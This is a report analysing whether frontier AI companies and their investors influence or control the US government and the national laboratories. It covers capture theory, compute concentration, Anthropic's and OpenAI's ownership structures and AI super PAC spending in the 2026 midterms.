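# The political power of frontier AI companies and their influence over government and the national laboratories

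## What would it mean for AI companies to control a government or a national laboratory?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general AI models. Investors have put very large sums into a handful of these companies, and federal agencies increasingly use their products. Critics charge that the companies and their backers are gaining control of the US government and of publicly owned research laboratories.

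The claim that AI companies have too much political power has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, the companies have unusual influence. Officials hear from them more than from other people, and policy ends up nearer to their wishes than it otherwise would. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) argues something like this about large technology firms in general. Such firms gain a great deal from a favourable rule, while everyone else loses only a little each, so he expects the firms to help write the restraints on themselves. In the strong form, the companies control the government, meaning that they get their way even when elected officials want something else. Dickinson's argument does not establish the strong claim, because a Congress that listens too much to Google can still vote against it.

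The word "lab" is also ambiguous. People in the industry call OpenAI or Anthropic a "lab", but the US Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, the most famous of which is Los Alamos. The department's page for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to build a shared AI platform for science, lists these laboratories alongside corporate partners such as OpenAI, Google and xAI. The two kinds of institution have little in common legally. An AI company has private owners, picks its own projects and can generally turn a customer away, while a national laboratory exists to do work the government wants done.

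### Who owns, runs and pays for a national laboratory

The arrangement dates from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Officials doubted that they could recruit the best scientists under civil-service rules, so they settled on a contract under which the government owned the sites and outsiders ran them. The Department of Energy still runs its laboratories this way, with few exceptions (Department of Energy, 2021). Higinbotham, in an overview of the department, counts sixteen such laboratories, plus one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, that the government operates itself.

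The outside contractor that operates a national laboratory may be a university, a consortium, a nonprofit or a company. Iowa State University runs Ames Laboratory, Stanford University runs the SLAC accelerator laboratory, and the nonprofit Battelle Memorial Institute runs Pacific Northwest. The DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* lists no AI company as a contractor. Laboratory scientists are employees of the contractor, not the federal government. Higinbotham notes that they may consult for industry and join start-ups based on laboratory technology. An AI company therefore has lawful, ordinary ways to build ties with them.

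The government sets a national laboratory's research objectives and controls security, safety and spending, while the contractor handles daily operations. Congress appropriates the Department of Energy's money each year, and the department's research programmes then allocate the laboratories' research funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science*.

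The country's 41 contractor-run federal research centres, 16 of them the Energy Department's, spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. Federal agencies paid 98.4% of that, and businesses paid $256.7 million, or 0.8%. The survey counts only spending, so it would not include a model that a company lends free of charge.

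Recent budgets suggest that the White House and Congress decide the laboratories' agenda between them, at least formally. The administration's proposal for fiscal 2026 would have cut major laboratory programmes while Energy Secretary Chris Wright promised a federal focus on AI, as E&E News' *How Chris Wright is remaking the national labs* describes. But Congress left most laboratories within about a tenth of their 2025 funding, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026). The same tables show that the administration is seeking cuts again for 2027, with 16% less for Oak Ridge and about half as much for the National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory.

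Federal procurement rules add duties that affect dealings with AI companies. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, explains that these centres may see government and supplier data that ordinary contractors would not. In return, they must act objectively and independently in the public interest, avoid organisational conflicts of interest, and disclose their activities fully to their sponsoring agency. They may not use their privileged access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. At least once every five years, the sponsoring agency must also review whether it still needs each centre and whether another source could do the work. As AI companies learn to do more of the research, it becomes harder to conclude that only the laboratory can do it.

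In practice, contractors tend to stay. Battelle has held the contract for Pacific Northwest since the mid-1960s, and the department has never put it out to competition. Iowa State won Ames in a 2007 competition and now has an extension to the end of 2031, according to the newer list in the DOE Office of Science's *Management and Operating (M&O) Contracts*. Gallo reports both sides of a long-running dispute over whether the department supervises its contractors well. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, began listing the department's contract management as a high risk for fraud and waste in the early 1990s, and since 2009 has limited the warning to major contracts in nuclear clean-up and nuclear weapons. Three think tanks, including the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, complained in 2013 that the department supervised too much,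 with hundreds of its staff on site double-checking decisions that belonged to laboratory managers.

Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, the three largest national laboratories, do the research and design behind the US nuclear arsenal. They come under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Congress gave them about $11 billion of department money for fiscal 2026. The administration has asked for $13.9 billion for 2027, a rise of 27%, in a budget that would shrink twelve of the other fourteen laboratories. Contractors run these three as well, but much of their work is secret, so outsiders would find it harder than at other laboratories to learn how much a laboratory depends on one company's model.

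### Influence, dependence, capture and control

Arguments about AI companies and government slide easily between four ideas that call for different evidence.

| Term | Meaning | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | A company changes what officials decide, and they remain able to decide otherwise | The decision moved after the company pressed for it, and officials have turned the company down on comparable matters |
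| Dependence | A public body cannot do its work without a supplier, except at high cost or after long delay | The months and dollars it would take to restore the work if the supplier left |
| Regulatory capture | Public rules or agencies come to serve the regulated industry in place of the public | A stated account of the public interest, a shift of policy away from it, and industry action intended to cause that shift |
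| Control | A company's preference prevails over that of elected officials, who cannot in practice refuse | A conflict that the company won, in which officials had no refusal they could afford |

Seeking influence is a normal part of politics, and unions and universities do it too. A government's dependence on a company does not by itself determine which of them gets its way. Replacing Battelle, which has run Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for sixty years, would be slow and costly for the Department of Energy, yet the department still sets the laboratory's objectives.

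Capture has the longest academic history of the four. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. Unlike a firm, the state can tax, forbid and compel, so it can offer an industry subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures against substitute products, and legally enforced prices. Stigler thought an established industry would usually prefer barriers to subsidies, because subsidies would attract new firms that would take a share of them. Voters let this happen because each of them loses little from any one rule and has little reason to study it, while the firms concerned have a strong reason to do so.

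Stigler's evidence only weakly supported his theory. He compared the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s and found tighter limits where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks competed best with trains. He attributed this pattern to the railways' influence. In *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Carrigan and Coglianese report another explanation. Thinly populated states have longer hauls and less to fear from heavy trucks, so legislators concerned only with public safety might have set the same limits. Later events also counted against the theory. Within about a decade, the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking, removing the barriers that Stigler said industries prize, and had adopted environmental and consumer rules that industry opposed.

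Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, accept that capture is real but think people diagnose it far too readily. An industry may gain from a rule through coincidence or official error, or because the rule serves both the public and the industry. They therefore ask anyone alleging capture to define the public interest specifically enough that the definition could be shown to be wrong, to show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and to show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. As a cautionary example, they cite an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to share the railways' views as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter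 ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only that one man with an interest in the outcome predicted it.

The public-interest requirement is hard to apply because, as Engstrom (2013) points out, any charge of capture depends on a counterfactual about what policy would have served the public, and people disagree about which AI policies would do so. People who fear catastrophic accidents and people who fear losing to China will see capture in opposite decisions. Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the industry has bent a rule, but the rule still does more good than having none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping the rule or replacing both it and the agency. They concede that requiring proof of intent will miss some real cases, but they consider over-diagnosis the bigger problem at present.

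Control is harder to observe than its definition suggests, because a company with enough power may never need to fight the government openly. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) presents the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination, in which one party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity, even if it never does. The standard example is a slave with a kind master, who is left alone but is still not free. To apply this account to a government, we can ask what officials could do to a company that crossed them. If they could cancel its contracts, fine it or compel it to act, the company lacks impunity, even when relations are friendly. This test can be used when there is no open conflict, but it requires some speculation, and an actual conflict is much better evidence.

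### An invented case

Suppose a national laboratory that studies battery materials wants an AI model to write simulation code and plan experiments. Two companies offer one. The first sends engineers for a month, free of charge, and the director picks its model. This is influence rather than control, because the director could have taken the other offer, which was also workable.

Three years later the laboratory has built hundreds of routines around the model, and the people who understood the older software have retired. Moving to the rival would take eighteen months and $60 million, according to an internal review. The laboratory now depends on the company, though nobody has done anything improper and the research may well be going better than before.

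Then the company wants to keep the laboratory's unpublished measurements and train its next model on them, and the laboratory objects that the public paid for the data. The Department of Energy is drafting a rule on this question. Company lawyers supply the wording, and their emails show that they expect the public to get nothing in return. The department drops its earlier plan to charge for such data and adopts their text. If the plan to charge reflected a sound view of the public interest, this meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. It would not meet that standard if department scientists had written the same rule unprompted because they believed that free data speeds up discovery, even though the company would have gained just as much.

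A company that prevails over a laboratory director does not yet have control, because the director is not an elected official and the company must still deal with the energy secretary, the president and Congress. Suppose Congress passes a law to keep the data in public hands, and the company responds by threatening to withdraw the model. If the government pays the $60 million and accepts the delay, the company had leverage but did not get its way. If the government gives way because it cannot stop the work for eighteen months and cannot compel the company to continue, the company controls that decision. In a less clear case, officials give way even though they could have paid and accepted the delay, perhaps because a donor called them. This would not support the strong claim, because the officials were able to refuse.

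### Power that companies seek and power that comes unsought

At some points in that story the company had to act, by lending engineers or drafting a rule. Political scientists call this instrumental power. It works through lobbying, campaign money and appointments, and Carrigan and Coglianese's summary of Stigler adds fund-raising, jobs for party members and contracts with politicians' own businesses. At other points the company had structural power, which is the political weight a company has, even without lobbying, because government needs its investment or services.

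Instrumental power tends to leave records that an investigator can find, such as donation reports and lobbying disclosures, while structural power leaves few. The three-part standard for capture does not cover structural power, because when an official spares a company without being asked, the company need not have intended or done anything. An inquiry that looked only for capture could therefore clear an industry that the government had come to depend on thoroughly. The two kinds of power also need different remedies. A limit on campaign donations, for example, would not shorten a laboratory's eighteen-month switching time.

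President Dwight Eisenhower had both kinds in mind in his farewell address of 17 January 1961, which critics of corporate power in Washington still cite. The National Archives publishes the full text as *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*. Eisenhower, a former general, observed that the United States had acquired a permanent arms industry for the first time, and that yearly military spending exceeded the net income of all American corporations. He thought the industry necessary but warned against its "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought". He called the combination of armed forces and arms makers the military-industrial complex, a name still in use.

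Eisenhower's second warning was about science, and people usually quote only half of it. He said research had become so expensive that government contracts were replacing curiosity, and that federal money might come to dominate the nation's scholars. He then named the "equal and opposite danger" that public policy could "become the captive of a scientific-technological elite". He presented both as risks for citizens to watch and offered no evidence that either had happened. The first half of the warning still fits the national laboratories, which get 98% of their research money from the federal government. It fits the AI companies much less well, because private investors pay for most of what they build.

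## How does the AI companies' capital give them political weight?

Because private investors pay for most of what AI companies build, critics see this money as a source of structural power. They argue that frontier models are so expensive that only a few companies can train them, and that those companies attract a large share of the country's investment. In their view, growth and share prices come to depend on that investment, so officials avoid decisions that might hurt the companies. There is good evidence for the high costs and the scale of investment, weaker evidence that the economy depends on that investment, and little evidence that this dependence affects officials' decisions.

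### The cost of staying at the frontier

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on infrastructure and compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. It spent $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). OpenAI's spending has roughly tripled each year. Some of this money goes on serving customers, so a newcomer without customers would need less, but it would also have no revenue. Anthropic, which does have customers, still spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025 while taking in $4.6 billion, according to press coverage of its draft prospectus quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

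Companies already at the frontier have had little trouble raising money. Hutcheson's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* uses Anthropic as a case study to argue that a lack of finance is unlikely to stop frontier compute from growing in the near term. Anthropic's share offering on 19 November 2026 was the largest in history and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The offering and a private sale of shares to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia together raised $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic has also signed leases and other deals that oblige it to spend $900 billion on computing in the coming years, as WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record* notes.

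Much of that money will go to other technology companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

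Economists often summarise this concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a hundred equal firms score 100. US antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The table applies the index to the owners' chips, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. Four of the figures are Epoch AI's estimates, as reposted by longform.social. Google's is an assumption, based on its position well ahead of Microsoft. With that assumption, the five companies' 71% share implies a world total of about 20 million H100 equivalents.

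| Owner | Compute (millions of H100 equivalents) | Share of world total | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 (assumed) | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1 | 5% | 25 |
| Total for the five | 14.25 | 71.25% | 1,239 |

The remaining owners are all smaller than Oracle, so together they can add at most about 144 points, which puts the index between roughly 1,240 and 1,380. Putting Google at four or six million changes the index by less than 100 points. Ownership of compute is therefore concentrated, but the index is well below the agencies' threshold.

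That is some reassurance about competition for cloud customers, but it is a poor guide to political weight. The index treats the five as separate firms, though they would probably want the same thing on a proposed tax on data centres. As a single bloc, they would score more than 5,000. The index also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because they rent their compute, though they may matter more to officials than Oracle does. It doesn't measure how badly a government needs the compute or what it could use instead.

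### How much the economy relies on AI spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they expect to spend $720-740 billion over the full year. Not all of this spending is for AI. On Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*, the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh discusses a projection that the whole AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.63% of US GDP a year, a larger share than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms took.

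The US economy may depend less on this spending than its scale suggests. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the data-centre boom had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, after allowing for knock-on effects. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but Furman assumes that about three-quarters of this went on imports, which do not add to US output.

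Furman finds that the stock market boom that came with the buildout matters more than the buildout itself. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US listed companies since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, and people who feel richer spend more. Including this effect raises Furman's estimate to 0.6% of GDP and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points from the buildout alone. If the share gains vanished, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. Furman stresses that these figures come from a single model. It treats a bust as roughly a boom in reverse, so a crash that frightened lenders could reduce growth more.

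Other evidence also suggests a modest effect so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds only small effects on jobs and productivity. Furman adds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023-24 to 16.1%. Because the economy was already near full employment, extra demand from AI tends to push up interest rates, which hurts builders and other borrowers. Some businesses therefore have reason to welcome slower growth in AI investment.

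### Why officials might go easy on the companies

The claim that officials spare companies they rely on comes from *Politics and Markets* (1977), by the political scientist Charles Lindblom. Lindblom observed that in a market economy, business executives make many of the decisions that matter most to the public, such as how many people to employ and where to build. If those decisions go badly, voters blame the government. Officials cannot order firms to invest, so they have to induce them with favourable taxes and rules, and they pay attention to what business wants before anyone lobbies them. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business. His essay "The Market as Prison" (1982) added that the penalty for upsetting business is automatic, because firms that expect lower profits invest less and jobs disappear, even if nobody meant to punish the government.

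Lindblom was writing about business as a whole, and his account applies only partly to a single AI company. If the government cancelled Anthropic's contracts, customers could move to OpenAI or Google, and total investment might hardly change. But a tax on all data centres, or a licensing rule that delayed every new frontier model, would threaten investment across the industry. Structural power should therefore matter much more in decisions that affect the whole industry than in disputes with one company.

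Decisions about AI show signs of the mechanism Lindblom described. Some economists calculated that AI spending produced 39%, or even 92%, of US growth in 2025. President Donald Trump and his advisers took such figures to mean that regulation must not hold AI back, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*. Goldman Sachs economists have since put the contribution of AI investment at "basically zero", largely because so much of the equipment comes from abroad. But Lindblom's mechanism depends on what officials believe, so a mistaken estimate can protect the industry just as a correct one can. Such estimates can also have the opposite effect, as when Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat, took the same figures to mean that the economy was dangerously reliant on AI.

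Trade policy is a more concrete case. In mid-2025 Trump exempted servers and other AI inputs from his global tariffs, and they now enter the country almost tariff-free, according to the Cato Institute. Lindblom would predict this, since a tariff on servers would have raised the cost of the investment that officials wanted. But companies may also have lobbied for the exemption, which would be instrumental power, or officials may have judged that American factories could not supply the equipment. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know whom the officials heard from and what they feared would happen without the exemption.

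Even if structural power explains the exemption, it does not give the companies control, because officials could still refuse them in practice. By Furman's estimate, losing the whole boom would reduce growth by about three-quarters of a percentage point over two years. No president would want that before an election, but a government could survive it.

### Who decides what the companies ask for

At most of the leading AI companies, the investors who supply the capital have little say over policy, although critics of AI money often speak of the companies and their investors as one interest.

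Anthropic is the best-documented case because it has just gone public. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. The seven founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so public holders of ordinary shares cannot outvote them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of independent trustees, elects and removes a majority of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. On thezvi's reading of the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders' special share lapses only once the voting group has had fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days and another 450 days have passed, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns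 of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires its directors to weigh the public good against shareholders' returns. They can therefore support a regulation that would cost investors money. They can also press for rules that the public dislikes, because the directors themselves judge what benefits humanity.

OpenAI reached a different arrangement when it restructured in October 2025. Its nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint the for-profit company's board and held about 26% of the shares. Microsoft held about 27%, and later funding rounds have changed these proportions. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes the large technology companies' stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic as hedges on their own AI work, and as too small to give any of them control.

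Individuals tend to control the older companies. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a majority of votes at Alphabet, Google's parent, and Mark Zuckerberg has special voting shares at Meta. SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, concentrated power in Elon Musk when it listed its shares in June, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. A few founders therefore decide how to use political weight that comes from other people's savings. Investors who want something different from government can still spend their own money on elections.

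Amazon and Google's leverage over Anthropic comes from their role as suppliers. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, whether or not it uses the compute. Cloud marketplaces, where customers buy Claude through their Amazon, Google or Microsoft accounts, brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that these relationships create conflicts of interest that are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Anthropic also warns that its suppliers may put their own computing needs first. The suppliers could in principle use this leverage to press Anthropic on political questions too, though its warnings concern commercial risks.

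Ordinary financial pressure on Anthropic is weaker. According to thezvi, it had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. The company could ignore an unhappy investor for some time, although its spending commitments are far larger than its cash.

### Rivals, open models and nervous investors

Competition limits how far any of these companies can use investment as a threat. Like a car maker, an AI company can threaten to build in another state, but it cannot easily stop building, because its rivals would overtake it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Yet thezvi reads the company's filing as treating a slowdown as something the whole industry must do together. If Anthropic will not pause alone for safety, a threat to pause alone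 over a disliked regulation would not be very believable. The industry as a whole still has structural power, since officials could fear that a rule would make every company invest less at once.

Cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, challenge the argument's first premise. The best of them are only some months behind the leading closed models, so a company can offer useful AI without paying for frontier training. An agency that does not need the newest model could switch to an open one and depend less on OpenAI or Anthropic. It would still need compute, and might well rent it from one of the same five owners. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) doubt that open models will spread power very far if frontier models keep their lead, or if making money from open ones takes a lot of capital.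 They also expect the AI companies' political capital to weaken conventional regulation, but they assume the companies have this political capital and do not measure it.

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet lost almost $900 billion in market value this autumn after reporting their third-quarter results, more than half of it at Alphabet, according to a summary of Financial Times reporting in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Investors were reacting to the cost of the buildout. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months, as PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports. Officials would have less to lose from regulating a smaller industry, but while prices are falling they may be especially reluctant to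 pass a rule that voters could blame for a crash.

Investors' interests can also diverge from those of the AI companies they fund. Amazon and Google sell models that compete with Anthropic's, so a rule requiring cloud companies to treat all AI developers equally would help Anthropic and constrain its two largest corporate shareholders. Lina Khan opened an inquiry into their partnerships with Anthropic when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission. On other questions, the same stakes give the companies a shared interest. Amazon booked $62.9 billion in gains on private investments in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from Anthropic, so a law that sharply cut Anthropic's value would also reduce Amazon's reported profits.

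## What did AI money achieve in the 2026 US elections?

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the November 2026 midterms and the primaries before them, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The two candidates they spent the most to support both lost. The industry's best-known success was the defeat of a New York legislator behind an AI safety law, but the man who beat him holds much the same views. AI money may have mattered more in primaries that drew less attention, and nobody can yet tell how it will affect votes in the new Congress.

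### How the money reaches an election

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them, so it mostly buys its own advertising. It must name its donors to the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign-finance law. 501(c)(4) nonprofits, named after a section of the tax code, do not have to name their donors. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* explains that such a nonprofit may work on elections as long as that is not most of what it does. If it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC must report the gift, but the filing names only the nonprofit and not the nonprofit's own donors.

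Leading the Future, the first big AI network, started in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the technology writer Molly White's spending tracker, records $80.8 million in donations. Of this, $50 million came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in the names of its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. The network has a committee for Democratic races, Think Big, one for Republican races, American Mission, and a nonprofit that does not disclose its donors. OpenAI has tried to distance itself from its executives' politics, but Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Brockman and OpenAI's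 head of global affairs helped start the network.

Public First formed in response and wants stronger safeguards. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, run it, and it too has a committee for each party. Its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Citation Needed's *Public First* shows that Anthropic employees gave another $3.2 million directly to the super PACs, including $1 million from chief executive Dario Amodei.

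The donors of the other $40 million or so are mostly unknown. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that Public First's Democratic committee had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, including $15.4 million from the nonprofit. The committee's filings therefore do not identify the original donors of about three-quarters of its money. Leading the Future, which critics attack more often, is more open about the sources of most of its super PAC money.

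Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's donation on elections (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*), but the donation can still increase the nonprofit's election spending. A 501(c)(4) must keep election work below half of its activity, so every dollar reserved for other work lets the nonprofit spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

Meta set up its own committees, mainly for state races. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* reports $45 million for one that opposes state AI bills and $65 million for two others, though some accounts put the total at $65 million. The committees had spent little of this by June, when the anonymous tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* counted $1.9 million in spending.

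Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, spent far more than any of these sums. According to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, he spent more than $445 million, including $205 million on a failed attempt to elect Ken Paxton to the Senate from Texas. Most of the money went to support Republicans, and it should not count as AI lobbying. Other AI donors also gave heavily to parties. The Brockmans matched their $25 million for Leading the Future with $25 million for MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC. Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million in total, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Counting only the AI committees' money therefore understates what these donors spent to gain goodwill in Washington.

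### The most expensive races

Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its first target and spent about $8 million against him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that pro-regulation groups spent $19 million supporting him, about $15 million of it from Public First. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who took 39% of the vote.

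Leading the Future wanted Bores to lose, and he did. But observers had expected Lasher to win anyway, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) points out that Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either. The $27 million did not produce a congressman indebted to either side, though it may have affected which advocate of AI regulation won the seat.

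In South Carolina, Leading the Future backed the Republican senator Darline Graham, whom Trump had picked for the race. Counts of its spending range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million. Trump had carried the state by 18 points, but Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat whose advertisements called the senator "Data Center Darline".

Public First had more success with Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, two Democrats who had written state AI laws and who both won House seats. It gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. In Colorado it spent about $600,000 against Gabe Evans, the Republican incumbent whom Rutinel unseated. A super PAC focused mainly on AI regulation and funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen had also spent $977,000 helping Rutinel in the primary.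 Neither result shows that the money was decisive, and Rutinel won in a year when Republican incumbents were losing across the country.

### Why win rates mislead

Candidates backed by Leading the Future, the network that opposes strict regulation, won 41 of 48 congressional races (85%), and Public First's won 10 of 17 (59%), according to a Bloomberg report on NDTV Profit. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time. Many of its candidates held safe seats and would have won without its support, so its higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean it was more powerful.

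A super PAC that mostly backs favourites can report a high win rate without changing any result. A spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC and the model for Leading the Future, claimed 86 wins in 93 races, or 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how close they were. In White's count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, for a total of 84 out of 92, or 91%. If it had lost every competitive race, its win rate would still have been 80%.

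A fairer test compares the number of a committee's candidates who won with the number expected to win if it had spent nothing. Suppose that 40 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates each had a 97% chance of winning without help, and the other eight each had a 35% chance. We would then expect 40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.35 = 41.6 wins, slightly more than the 41 who actually won. These probabilities are invented, and a real test would need forecasts for each race from before the money arrived, but the example shows that an 85% win rate is compatible with the spending having had no effect.

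Counting candidates also doesn't show where the money went. Graham's loss is one result among 48, but she accounts for 14% of the $37.3 million in direct spending on congressional races that White's tracker records for the network. Bores accounts for another 22% but is not among the 48 because the network opposed him. Public First's record looks worse in dollars because its Democratic committee put 81% of its direct spending into Bores's losing campaign.

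Critics of the industry also have a misleading number. White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, published the morning after the vote, found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result. The table separates the two industries' money in those nine races, using White's figures, some of which include primary spending.

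| Race lost | Crypto money ($ millions) | AI money ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | 64.0 | none |
| South Carolina Senate | none | 4.1 |
| Wisconsin 1st District | 1.9 | none |
| Texas Senate | 1.4 | none |
| Michigan Senate | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Alabama 2nd District | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Iowa Senate | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Maine Senate | none | 0.8 |
| Kansas Senate | none | 0.1 |
| Total | 69.0 | 7.1 |

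AI groups supplied less than a tenth of the money in the nine defeats, and Leading the Future spent in only one of those races, South Carolina. Public First spent in Alabama, and the rest of the AI money came from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group. AI and crypto share some donors, chiefly Andreessen Horowitz, so their money can't be separated perfectly. Still, most of the losing money came from crypto, particularly in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won a return to the Senate.

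All nine winners were also Democrats. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about living costs and the war in Iran. The main Republican Senate super PAC, which has no special interest in AI, spent more than $558 million and lost its five most expensive races. Any group that backed Republicans in close contests was going to do badly, regardless of what voters thought of its donors.

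Sledge calculated in late October that contested general elections had received only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending. The Republicans that Leading the Future supported in Montana and North Carolina also lost, while Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat it had supported in the primary, kept a contested seat in Florida. These results are too few to show whether the committees' advertising works.

### Nominees, deterrence and backlash

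The two networks put $50.7 million into primaries. Outside money could plausibly have the most effect there, because fewer people vote, many of the candidates are little known, and in a safe seat the primary in effect chooses the member of Congress. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Like the later figure, this is weak evidence that the money made a difference, since many of the candidates were incumbents. Jesse Jackson Jr. lost in Illinois despite $1.4 million in support.

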